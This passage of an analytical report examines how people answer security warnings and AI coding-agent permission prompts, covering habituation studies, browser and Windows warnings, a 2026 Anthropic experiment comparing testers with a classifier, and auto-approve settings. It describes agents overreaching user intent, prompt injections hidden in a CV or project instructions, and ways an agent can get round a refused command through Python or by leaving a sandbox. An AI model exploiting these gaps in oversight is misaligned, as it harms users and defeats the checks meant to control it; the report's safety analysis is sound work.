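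Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the changing-warning group either, yet that group went on rejecting most forbidden apps. This is a good argument that the 21-point gap between the groups at the end came from how the warnings looked. Both groups started at 87%, so the changing warnings weren't more alarming from the beginning. But the changing-warning group's rejection rate also fell by 11 points, and that decline could come from habituation, learning that the warnings were false alarms, or boredom with the task.

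The starting figure of 87% is probably also too high for real use, because more than a third of the warnings in the experiment contained a forbidden permission. Real warnings usually concern something harmless, and the factory inspectors Swain and Guttmann studied did worst when defects were rare.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

Datasets from real products are less controlled but much larger. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013 to users who had agreed to share usage data. The study counted how often people clicked through to the page instead of leaving.

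| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing imitation of a real one | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity (certificate warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings in both browsers come from a Google list of dangerous sites that has very few false positives. Almost everyone who clicks through is therefore going to a dangerous site, so the click-through rate is close to a miss rate. On these figures, the warnings would earn a credit of 4 to 14 in plant analysts' terms, comparable to the usual 10 for a human check.

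A website proves its identity to the browser with a digital certificate. The browser shows a certificate warning when this check fails, which can happen because an attacker is intercepting the connection or because the owner let the certificate expire. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work that found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. A user who clicks through may be making a mistake or may have correctly recognised a false alarm, so the 70% figure is an approval rate, and the miss rate is unknown.

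Laboratory studies can make warnings look less effective than they are. In one, 68% of participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it, and in others 55% to 80% ignored the Firefox certificate warnings then in use. These results supported a widespread belief that warnings are useless, which Akhawe and Felt disputed. But more than 40% of participants in one of these studies said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords.

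The field data have biases too. Akhawe and Felt think their figures may be too high, because people who volunteer usage data may be more willing to click through things in general. Warnings were also rare. Chrome installations that displayed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks, and those that displayed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four. An agent can ask for that many approvals in a few minutes. Obeying a browser warning usually means giving up one web page, whereas refusing an agent's request interrupts work the user asked for.

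Those averages also suggest that frequency alone doesn't explain why Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings three times as often as malware warnings, since they saw only slightly more certificate warnings. False alarms are a more likely reason, although the average may include a group of users who saw certificate warnings constantly.

Within certificate warnings, the pattern does look like fatigue. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer that the browser doesn't recognise, made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also decided faster on the most common error, with a median of about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

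Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but mention that people may instead be responding sensibly to what they know about the site. Some sites always have an unrecognised issuer, so regular visitors expect the warning, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. The logs don't contain the sites' addresses, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

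Technical skill did not reliably protect people. On Firefox, Linux users clicked through 18% of malware warnings and 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 7% and 9% for Windows users. People running Chrome's daily test version clicked through 55% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the ordinary version. On Chrome, however, Windows users clicked through malware warnings more often than Linux users did, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that users of test versions are more skilled. Users of coding agents still probably have more in common with these groups than with the average person, so an analyst shouldn't assume that expertise lowers the miss rate.

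### The gap between Chrome and Firefox

Users clicked through Chrome's certificate warning at more than twice the rate of Firefox's, a gap of 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt considered several possible causes, most of which concern the product more than its users.

Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and Chrome required one. But malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, and Chrome users still clicked through them more often. Firefox's certificate warning also looked different from Chrome's, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt thought this probably contributed to the gap in click-through rates for certificate warnings. But the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different, and the gaps for those were only 16 and 9 percentage points.

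Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate errors on a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Users could not bypass about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. The study counted only warnings that users could bypass, so Chrome's figure left out the sites where people were most likely to be careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

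The browsers also differed in how often they repeated a warning. When a Firefox user accepted a bad certificate, the browser by default saved the choice and stopped showing the warning for that site and certificate. Chrome showed it on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who behaves the same way in both browsers, coming across two sites with bad certificates, leaving the first and visiting the second nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

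The same problem affects any approval rate for agent prompts. A harness that offers standing approvals will stop showing prompts that people would have approved, so the approval rate for the remaining prompts will fall even if nobody has become more careful. Approval rates for two products are comparable only if both products treat earlier approvals the same way.

Repetition may also have changed users' behavior. Chrome didn't remember their choices, so they may have seen more warnings and paid less attention to each one. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this mattered but had not measured how often people returned to the same sites. They planned an experiment in which Chrome would remember exceptions.

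In 21% of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for accepting a bad certificate, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent. This is evidence that some users don't click blindly, but most left a standing approval in place because the box was already ticked.

### Android permissions before installation

Browser warnings name a specific danger and advise the user to leave. Early versions of Android only listed the permissions an app wanted, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and let the user accept all of them or cancel the installation. The list appeared after the user had pressed "Download", so they had already chosen the app when they were asked to judge it.

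For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know the permission lists existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, although 24% of laboratory participants showed reasonable understanding.

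Failures to notice or understand a warning come before habituation. In the model Felt and colleagues followed, a warning changes what people do only if they first notice it, then understand it, believe it and care about it. Felt's team didn't study belief or motivation because most people had already failed to notice or understand the warning. The students in the later app-store experiment rejected 87% of forbidden apps at first, largely because the researchers had told them what to look for and tested them on it.

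Even a careful reader could have drawn the wrong conclusion from these permission lists. When Felt and colleagues wrote a quiz question about the camera permission, they assumed it covered taking pictures but not access to stored photos. They later found that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission. The list was accurate about the camera, but a user who refused that permission would have been wrong to think their photos were safe.

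The study also found that one in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion on which permissions had made them cancel an installation. Most survey respondents claimed to have done so, which suggests that people overstate how often they act on warnings. Felt and colleagues thought this attentive minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews of intrusive apps. This works for an app that many people install, but an agent's command usually appears once, on one person's screen, so no earlier user can warn them about it.

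### Windows User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC), introduced in Windows Vista, comes closer to an agent's request for approval. It asked for permission whenever a program or the user tried to change the system, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall. Windows showed the prompt on a separate screen that other programs couldn't reach, so that malicious software couldn't imitate it.

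*User Account Control*, an October 2008 post by Fathi, Microsoft's vice president for core operating system development, reports the company's own figures on Vista's prompts. In the months after Vista's release, 50% of sessions included at least one prompt. A session lasts until the user logs off or 24 hours pass. With the first service pack, a large update to Vista, this fell to 33%, partly because developers had rewritten programs that asked for administrator rights without needing them. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

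Users who ran their own home machines approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. Fathi worried that people were "responding out of habit" because there were so many prompts. The approval rate can't confirm this, since most of the prompts were harmless. The rate rose slightly as prompts became rarer, perhaps because habits outlasted the prompts that created them, or because the updates removed prompts that people used to refuse.

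A laboratory study at Microsoft is better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. Habituation or poor wording could explain this, and Fathi admits the dialogs were hard to decipher. With new designs that showed where a file came from and whether its publisher was verified, 83% of participants could explain the dialog. Fathi doesn't give the size of either study, and people seeing a design for the first time in a usability test haven't had time to become habituated to it.

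Customers complained more about redundant prompts than about danger. One objected to being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Those prompts were false alarms because the user had started the action and already knew about it. A prompt about something a program did on its own is more informative.

*User Account Control (UAC)* (Microsoft, 2009) describes four settings in Windows 7, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts at all. The new default asked only when programs tried to make changes, not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft argued that people could then focus on the prompts that remained.

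The change may make a person more likely to refuse a harmful action when a prompt appears, but on an event tree it also moves some actions to the branch where no prompt appears. It relies on Windows to tell the user's own actions from those of a program imitating the user, and several readers of Microsoft's post asked how Windows could do that. A harness that skips prompts for "safe" agent actions involves the same tradeoff.

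### Which changes to a warning helped

Warnings that interrupt people protect them much better than warnings they can ignore, but interruption alone doesn't guarantee protection. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails and saw different warnings when they followed the links. Nobody fell for the attack when Firefox's warning blocked their way, but 45% did with a similar blocking warning in Internet Explorer. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that they could ignore without doing anything.

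The placement of the explanation also matters. Chrome put the specific certificate error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between types of error. Firefox gave the reason only in a second dialog, after users had begun to bypass the warning, and 80% to 88% of them confirmed the exception for nearly every type of error. Users rarely opened further information. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

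Extra clicks did little to deter people. About 85% of users who reached Firefox's final dialog confirmed the exception. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision about a warning and that further clicks don't make them reconsider. If so, the answer to a second "Are you sure?" depends almost entirely on the first approval.

Researchers tested only one of these measures, changing the warning's appearance, against habituation over several weeks. Vance and colleagues' review also mentions a 2007 laboratory experiment in which randomly placing the answer buttons made people ignore warnings less often in risky situations. Users then have to look at the dialog long enough to find the right button, but they may not read it.

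Warnings may also need to look different from everything else on the screen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment on how habituation spreads. People who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings, even though they could consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when warnings looked distinct or people had to respond to them in a different way. If a program also uses a similar box to confirm ordinary things, counting only its security prompts may therefore understate how much repetition a person has been through.

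Little is known about how long these benefits last. The changing warnings kept an advantage for three weeks, but they became less effective over that time, and the researchers had to keep rotating 16 variants. Weekly click-through on Firefox's malware warning stayed within one percentage point of its average, so a rare and accurate warning can keep working for at least a month without changing its appearance. Weekly rates for Chrome's malware warning varied more, from 11% to 25%. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to cases in which a well-known site loaded something from a dangerous one, and users trusted the well-known site more than the warning.

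### The approval branch

An event tree with one fixed probability of refusal treats a person's first prompt of the day and their fiftieth as the same check. The app-store experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the invented tree from earlier, a prompt appears for 60% of harmful actions, and 40% of the damage is permanent. If people refuse 87% of the harmful actions they are asked about, the chance of permanent loss per harmful proposal is 0.19. At 55%, the rate among students after three weeks with an unchanging warning, the chance rises to 0.27 with the same agent and harness. At 76%, the rate with the changing warning, it is 0.22.

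These refusal rates probably overstate how often users would reject harmful agent requests. The students knew which four requests to reject, whereas a user has to work out which commands are harmful. Two online experiments that Vance and colleagues describe are closer to that situation. In the first, Bravo-Lillo and others displayed a dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. In the second, more frequent dialogs cut the share who noticed to a third. A user who has approved a long run of test commands is in a similar position when a deletion appears in the same box.

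To judge how likely a person was to catch a harmful action, an investigator needs to know what came before it. The harness's log may show how many prompts the person had answered that day, how long it had been since the last one, and how many earlier prompts were harmless. Screenshots or the program's source code can show whether the harmful prompt looked different from the others. If the agent made two harmful proposals in quick succession, the two answers are dependent, because the same tired person gave both.

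The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The figure of 2.7% per warning comes from students who saw fewer than five warnings a day, and an agent can produce more than that in a few minutes. Applying the figure to hundreds of prompts in an afternoon would be guesswork. The decline that researchers measured with agent prompts in 2026 is a better starting point for estimating the effect at that rate.

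## The 2026 test of 1,053 people approving agent commands

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on how well people answer an agent's permission prompts when dozens can arrive in one sitting. The post announced that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, would be the default. People refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

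### What the testers did

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, away from their own projects. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

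Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused and 910 approved, a miss rate of 86%. Sampling error alone would put that rate between about 84% and 88%. The worst factory inspectors in Swain and Guttmann's handbook did better, finding 30% of defects. Plant analysts usually assume that a human check cuts risk by a factor of ten, but the testers' answers cut it by a factor of about 1.16. The classifier let 116 commands through, which would cut the risk by a factor of about nine.

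In the invented event tree from earlier, a refusal rate of 13.6% gives a 0.37 chance of permanent loss per harmful proposal, compared with 0.40 with no prompts.

### Why the approval rate could not show this

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published when auto mode was new, gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may well be true, but users who read every prompt would approve just as many if nearly all the prompts were harmless.

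Suppose three users each answer 1,000 prompts, of which ten are harmful, and each user refuses 30.

| User | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every harmful prompt | 10 | 20 | 97% | 0% |
| Spots one in ten | 1 | 29 | 97% | 90% |
| Spots none | 0 | 30 | 97% | 100% |

An approval rate sets a minimum miss rate only when harmful prompts outnumber refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, 30 refusals could stop at most 30 of them, so the miss rate would be at least 70%. Harmful prompts are presumably much rarer in ordinary coding, so the approval rate there is consistent with any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

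The approval rate also hardly changes when people get better at catching harmful commands, so a company that tracked only that rate would not notice the improvement. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a user who goes from catching 13.6% of harmful commands to catching all of them lowers their approval rate from 97% to about 96.9%.

One way to measure a miss rate is to plant harmful prompts, as Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its user catches them. A company could do this with its own staff on their own projects, where they would have more at stake than Anthropic's testers had. But staff might behave differently if they knew that some dangerous prompts were drills.

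Anthropic compares the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject, where a plan is Claude's description of work it proposes to do. It concludes that people scrutinise plans more. But a user can reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way. A permission prompt gives them less to disagree with, since it usually shows a command but not what the command will do to their files, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Both figures also mix harmful and harmless requests, so the 39% isn't evidence that people catch dangerous plans. It does suggest that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, and that a general reluctance to interrupt the agent is a poor explanation for the 3%.

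### Refusals over a session

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

This fall cuts the odds to about a quarter of their starting value. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, each warning cut the odds by 2.7%, which also leaves about a quarter when compounded over 50 warnings. The agreement may be luck, because Anthropic reports broad bands instead of exact counts, and the students in the app-store experiment had a night's rest after every five or so warnings.

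Anthropic does not say whether the researchers randomised how many prompts each tester answered before the dangerous one. If they didn't, the decline could come from differences between people. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts in the same time, so the group that reached 50 may have contained more of them from the start. The refusal rate would then fall even if nobody became less attentive. The classifier's flat line makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise, but it doesn't rule out this difference between testers.

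Fatigue within the session would explain few of the approvals of the dangerous command. If everyone had refused it at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Unlike the students in the app-store experiment, the testers had no training in what to reject, and most approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may have formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, and others may not have read or understood the command.

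### What the person and the classifier both missed

Anthropic also compared the two checks command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused six that the classifier allowed. Together with the two totals, these counts give the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
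| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5.2%, so both checks missed 110. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have refused 13.6%, or about 16, and both checks would have missed about 100. A shortfall in refusals that large would happen by chance less than one time in 100.

Given the person's overall miss rate of 0.864, the nuclear handbook's dependence equations predict a miss rate after a classifier miss of 0.88 at moderate dependence and 0.93 at high dependence. The measured rate was 110 out of 116, or 0.95, slightly above the prediction for high dependence.

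That figure is imprecise because it rests on six refusals. The 95% confidence interval for the share that people caught is about 2% to 11%, which corresponds to a miss rate of 0.89 to 0.98. Independence falls outside this range and moderate dependence falls narrowly outside it, while high dependence is well inside. On the continuous measure that Yang and Park used, dependence is about 62%, but anything from about 20% to 86% would fit the data.

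The interval also treats the 116 commands as separate cases. If the researchers planted only a handful of different commands, most of the 116 could be repeats of one that the classifier always allowed, and the uncertainty would be greater.

The level of dependence changes if the person's decision is treated as the first check. People approved 910 commands, and the classifier missed 110 of them, or 12.1%. That is barely above its overall miss rate of 11.0% and counts as nearly zero dependence on the handbook's scale. People approved almost everything, so knowing that a person approved a command reveals very little about it. The classifier allowed only about one in nine commands, so the ones it missed are an unusual group. An analyst therefore has to decide which check comes second before choosing a level.

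Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped six more of the 1,053 commands, lowering the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the person's errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, the person would have stopped about 16 more instead of six. The person is a weak second check mainly because people miss 86% of dangerous commands, and partly because they tend to miss the same ones as the classifier.

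Dependence could be higher in a real product. The testers had no reason to think that anything else was checking the commands, but a user who knows that a classifier has already allowed a command may expect it to be safe and look less carefully, like a plant checker who trusts the operator.

The person and the classifier could have missed the same commands without influencing each other, because some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only a build folder, but in another it also deletes the source code and the project's history. The command's text is the same in both projects, so someone judging by the text alone could not tell the difference.

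Wu and colleagues then built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the tasks under six existing approval systems. It occurred in 7.8% under their own system, which first runs the command in a sandbox and examines its effects. One of the six was auto mode, but with another company's model as the classifier, so its score is weak evidence about how Anthropic's version would perform.

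The commands in Anthropic's experiment were visibly dangerous, so hidden effects probably explain few of the 110 commands that both the person and the classifier missed. If both read only the text, they would both miss commands like those of Wu and colleagues much more often.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from zero, for something reversible on the user's own machine, to ten, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database would score seven.

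Harmful actions of severity seven or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had 10,000 sessions and serious unrequested harm occurred in ten of each. If the monitoring flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The published gap could appear even if the two modes were equally safe. The real difference could also be larger than the published one, if the monitoring flagged harmless sessions more often in manual mode.

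Users also chose their own mode. Some probably kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where an accident is more likely to be severe. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage and would make auto mode look worse.

The grading could favour the classifier too. If the grading model tends to overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier, harms the classifier let through would be less likely to appear in the results. Anthropic does not name the grading model or report how often people agreed with it.

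A harmful action in a manual session may have matched a standing approval and run without a prompt. If so, no one approved that specific action, and it belongs on a different branch of the event tree.

Manual approval did worse than the classifier in both the experiment and the flagged sessions, but the gap was larger in the experiment. People missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier in the experiment, while manual sessions had about 2.6 times the share of serious harm. Selection may account for the difference. People may also be better at checking work they care about, or the classifier may do worse on the harmful actions that agents actually propose.

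### Weaknesses of the experiment

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. It paid for the study, reported it in the article that announced the new default, and put that default into effect a week later. The article gives totals but not the planted commands or each tester's results, so outsiders can't check how obvious the danger was. Anthropic hired two outside companies to test the classifier with synthetic attacks and with malicious instructions planted in material the agent read, but neither exercise tested people.

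However, the gap between 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier is too wide for ordinary bias to explain, and the low figure for people fits what other researchers have found about repeated prompts. Willison (2026), an independent developer who often writes about AI agent security, accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps does not make them safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions. He gave the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a package that secretly sends the user's data away, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that.

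The testers also had little reason to care. The code was not theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In one of the laboratory studies of browser warnings, people using their own passwords clicked through about a third less often than participants overall. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that participants adjusted their oversight of AI systems to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When short of time, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. If having a stake cut the testers' miss rate by a third, they would still approve about 58% of dangerous commands.

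Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused the harmless prompts around the planted one. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as real users do, about 32 of the 143 refusals may have been ones they would have given to any prompt. The rate of blocking harmless commands also matters for the classifier, because a classifier that blocked every command would miss nothing. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so that version was not blocking indiscriminately.

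Each tester saw one planted command, and all the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. Those may be where a person has the most to contribute. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic employees wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history, although the user would have known it wasn't.

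In the same article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment gives little support to that advice, because the testers caught so few of the commands, which were much easier to judge than such changes. The advice makes sense if people look far more carefully when a live system is at risk, but nobody has measured whether they do.

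The 89% also applies only to commands that reach the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that auto mode permits without consulting the classifier. Every unsafe edit among them got through. Those edits belong on the "no prompt" branch, and assigning them an 11% miss rate would understate the risk.

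### Experiments by other researchers

No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment with rare dangerous commands in long coding sessions. Three related experiments found miss rates from 24% to above 90%, depending on the conditions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an agent handling email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four interfaces. Volunteers approved 55% of the malicious requests when a conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth interface presented the same facts as the log and added a sentence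 explaining what they would likely lead to together, and volunteers approved 24%.

The volunteers took longer over the more detailed prompts, with a median of 33 seconds for the best interface and 16 for the conventional one. Their approval rate for legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. There were only 20 people per interface, and the gap between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. But even the worst of the four had a much lower miss rate than Anthropic's 86%. The most obvious difference is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when malicious requests are rare, and they call for experiments that vary the proportion of malicious requests.

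Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually approved 40% of the seven overreaching ones. The approval rate ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Without the phone call, which is hardly dangerous, the overall rate falls to 32%.

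Another group of 44 people in Yan's experiment saw prompts only for the ten actions a model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. They approved those seven 46% of the time, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. But the session took about 11 minutes, so people answering 18 prompts may not have had time to tire of them.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported the result closest to the low rate that Anthropic found. The study gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised, for example by hiding a note in a job applicant's CV, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Noticing a problem in an agent's work is a different task from refusing a command, but as in Anthropic's experiment, nobody had told the participants to expect an attack, and they were concentrating on getting the job done. Technical experts were often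 easier to deceive because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

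## Auto-approve modes and "don't ask again" rules in coding agents

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment saw a prompt for the dangerous command, and 13.6% of them refused it. In everyday use, many commands run without a prompt because the user has switched prompts off, approved a class of commands in advance, or left the decision to a classifier. These settings change the event tree in different places, so an investigator has to find out which one was active when the harmful command ran.

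### Six forms of approval

A single Claude Code prompt can offer both a "don't ask again" rule and an auto-approve mode. In one of Anthropic's published examples, the agent wants to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands that start this way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second and third answers also change what happens to later commands.

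A plain yes approves one command, and the agent asks again before the next command of the same kind. "Don't ask again" is a standing approval. According to Anthropic, it lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but for a shell command it is permanent in that project directory. A user may have forgotten the choice by the time it matters, several sessions later.

Users can also write their own rules. In Claude Code, a rule specifies a tool and often a text pattern, and determines whether the harness allows, blocks or asks about matching commands. Blocking rules apply in every mode, even bypass mode.

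Codex relies more on a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the default sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace and turns network access off. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the boundary and asks the user when it needs to go beyond it, so a command can ruin files inside the project without causing a prompt.

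With automated review, a model answers approval prompts in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands, with or without a sandbox.

In Codex, bypassing both the approval prompts and the sandbox requires setting the approval policy to "never" and choosing a sandbox mode with no restrictions. "Never" alone stops the prompts but leaves the sandbox in place, so a report that "approvals were off" could describe two different trees, one with the sandbox and one without it.

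Claude Code's bypass mode shows a warning the first time somebody uses it and saves their acceptance for later sessions. It still asks for approval before a few actions, such as deleting the home directory. In the terminal, Claude Code refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check covers only the two standard delete commands and can miss some uses of those.

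Claude Code also has a mode called "dontAsk", which refuses every action that would have needed a prompt. This is the opposite of what "don't ask again" does, and anyone reading a settings file after an incident could easily confuse the two.

| Form of approval | When somebody decides | What happens when a harmful action comes up |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | At that action | The person approves or refuses it |
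| For the session | Earlier in the session | It runs if the approval covers it |
| Pattern rule | When the user made the rule | It runs if its text matches |
| Sandbox | When the user or company set the boundary | It runs inside the boundary; leaving needs approval |
| Automated review | At that action, but a model decides | The model allows or blocks it |
| Bypass | When the user switched the mode on | It runs, with few exceptions |

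### How the products differ

Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of several coding agents, including Cursor (a code editor built around an agent), GitHub's Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor, and Google's terminal-based Gemini CLI. The file columns in this table cover only each agent's own file tools.

| Product | File edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Shell rules users can write | Sandbox |
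|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Wildcard patterns | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writes | Command prefixes | On, with a fallback |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | Wildcard patterns that can only allow | On, with a fallback |
| Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Regular expressions that can't force a prompt | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Regular expressions | Optional |

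Sandboxes often block legitimate work. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. All the products except Cursor also ship with 75 to 150 rules for shell commands.

These entries go out of date quickly. Claude Code's row describes manual approval, which is no longer its default, and the other agents' defaults may have changed too.

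### "Don't ask again" at step 3

Suppose that at step 3 of a session, the agent proposes running a short Python script that adds up a column of figures. The user sees that it is harmless and chooses "don't ask again" for Python commands. At step 150, the agent proposes running another Python script, which it wrote to delete old exports. Because of a mistake in a file path, the script will also delete the original data. The command begins with "python", so it matches the rule and runs without a prompt.

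The rule removed the branch point at step 150, where the user would have approved or refused the second script. The script ran as soon as the agent proposed it, and the only branch point left in the tree is whether anybody can restore the data. The user had made their decision 147 steps before the initiating event, about a different script.

An analyst would treat this prompt like the component that was already out of service in Idaho National Laboratory's course and set it to "failed" for every Python command. They would separately ask why the user made the rule and whether the prompt explained what the rule covered.

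The rule adds more risk when the user would have refused more of the harmful commands. As in the earlier worked tree, suppose that 40% of the damage is permanent. If the user would have refused 5% of harmful commands, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, the rule raises the chance of permanent loss from 0.38 to 0.40. If they would have refused 87%, like the students at the start of the app-store experiment, it raises the chance from about 0.05 to 0.40.

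The rule may even help overall, because it saves the user from answering dozens of harmless Python prompts. Suppose this keeps the user's refusal rate for other commands at 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, instead of letting it fall to 5%. The user then refuses more harmful proposals with the rule than without it, provided that more than about 29% (5/17) of all harmful proposals are not Python commands. This assumes that answering prompts caused the decline in the testers' refusal rate, which Anthropic's experiment did not establish.

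A Python rule is unlikely to meet that condition, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. If the user refuses a delete command, the agent can delete the same files with Python without a prompt. In Claude Code, a command that fails in the sandbox can by default run again outside it, and Anthropic notes that an allow rule can approve the second attempt without a prompt. One click could then remove both the prompt and the sandbox, so an analyst can't count them as independent safeguards.

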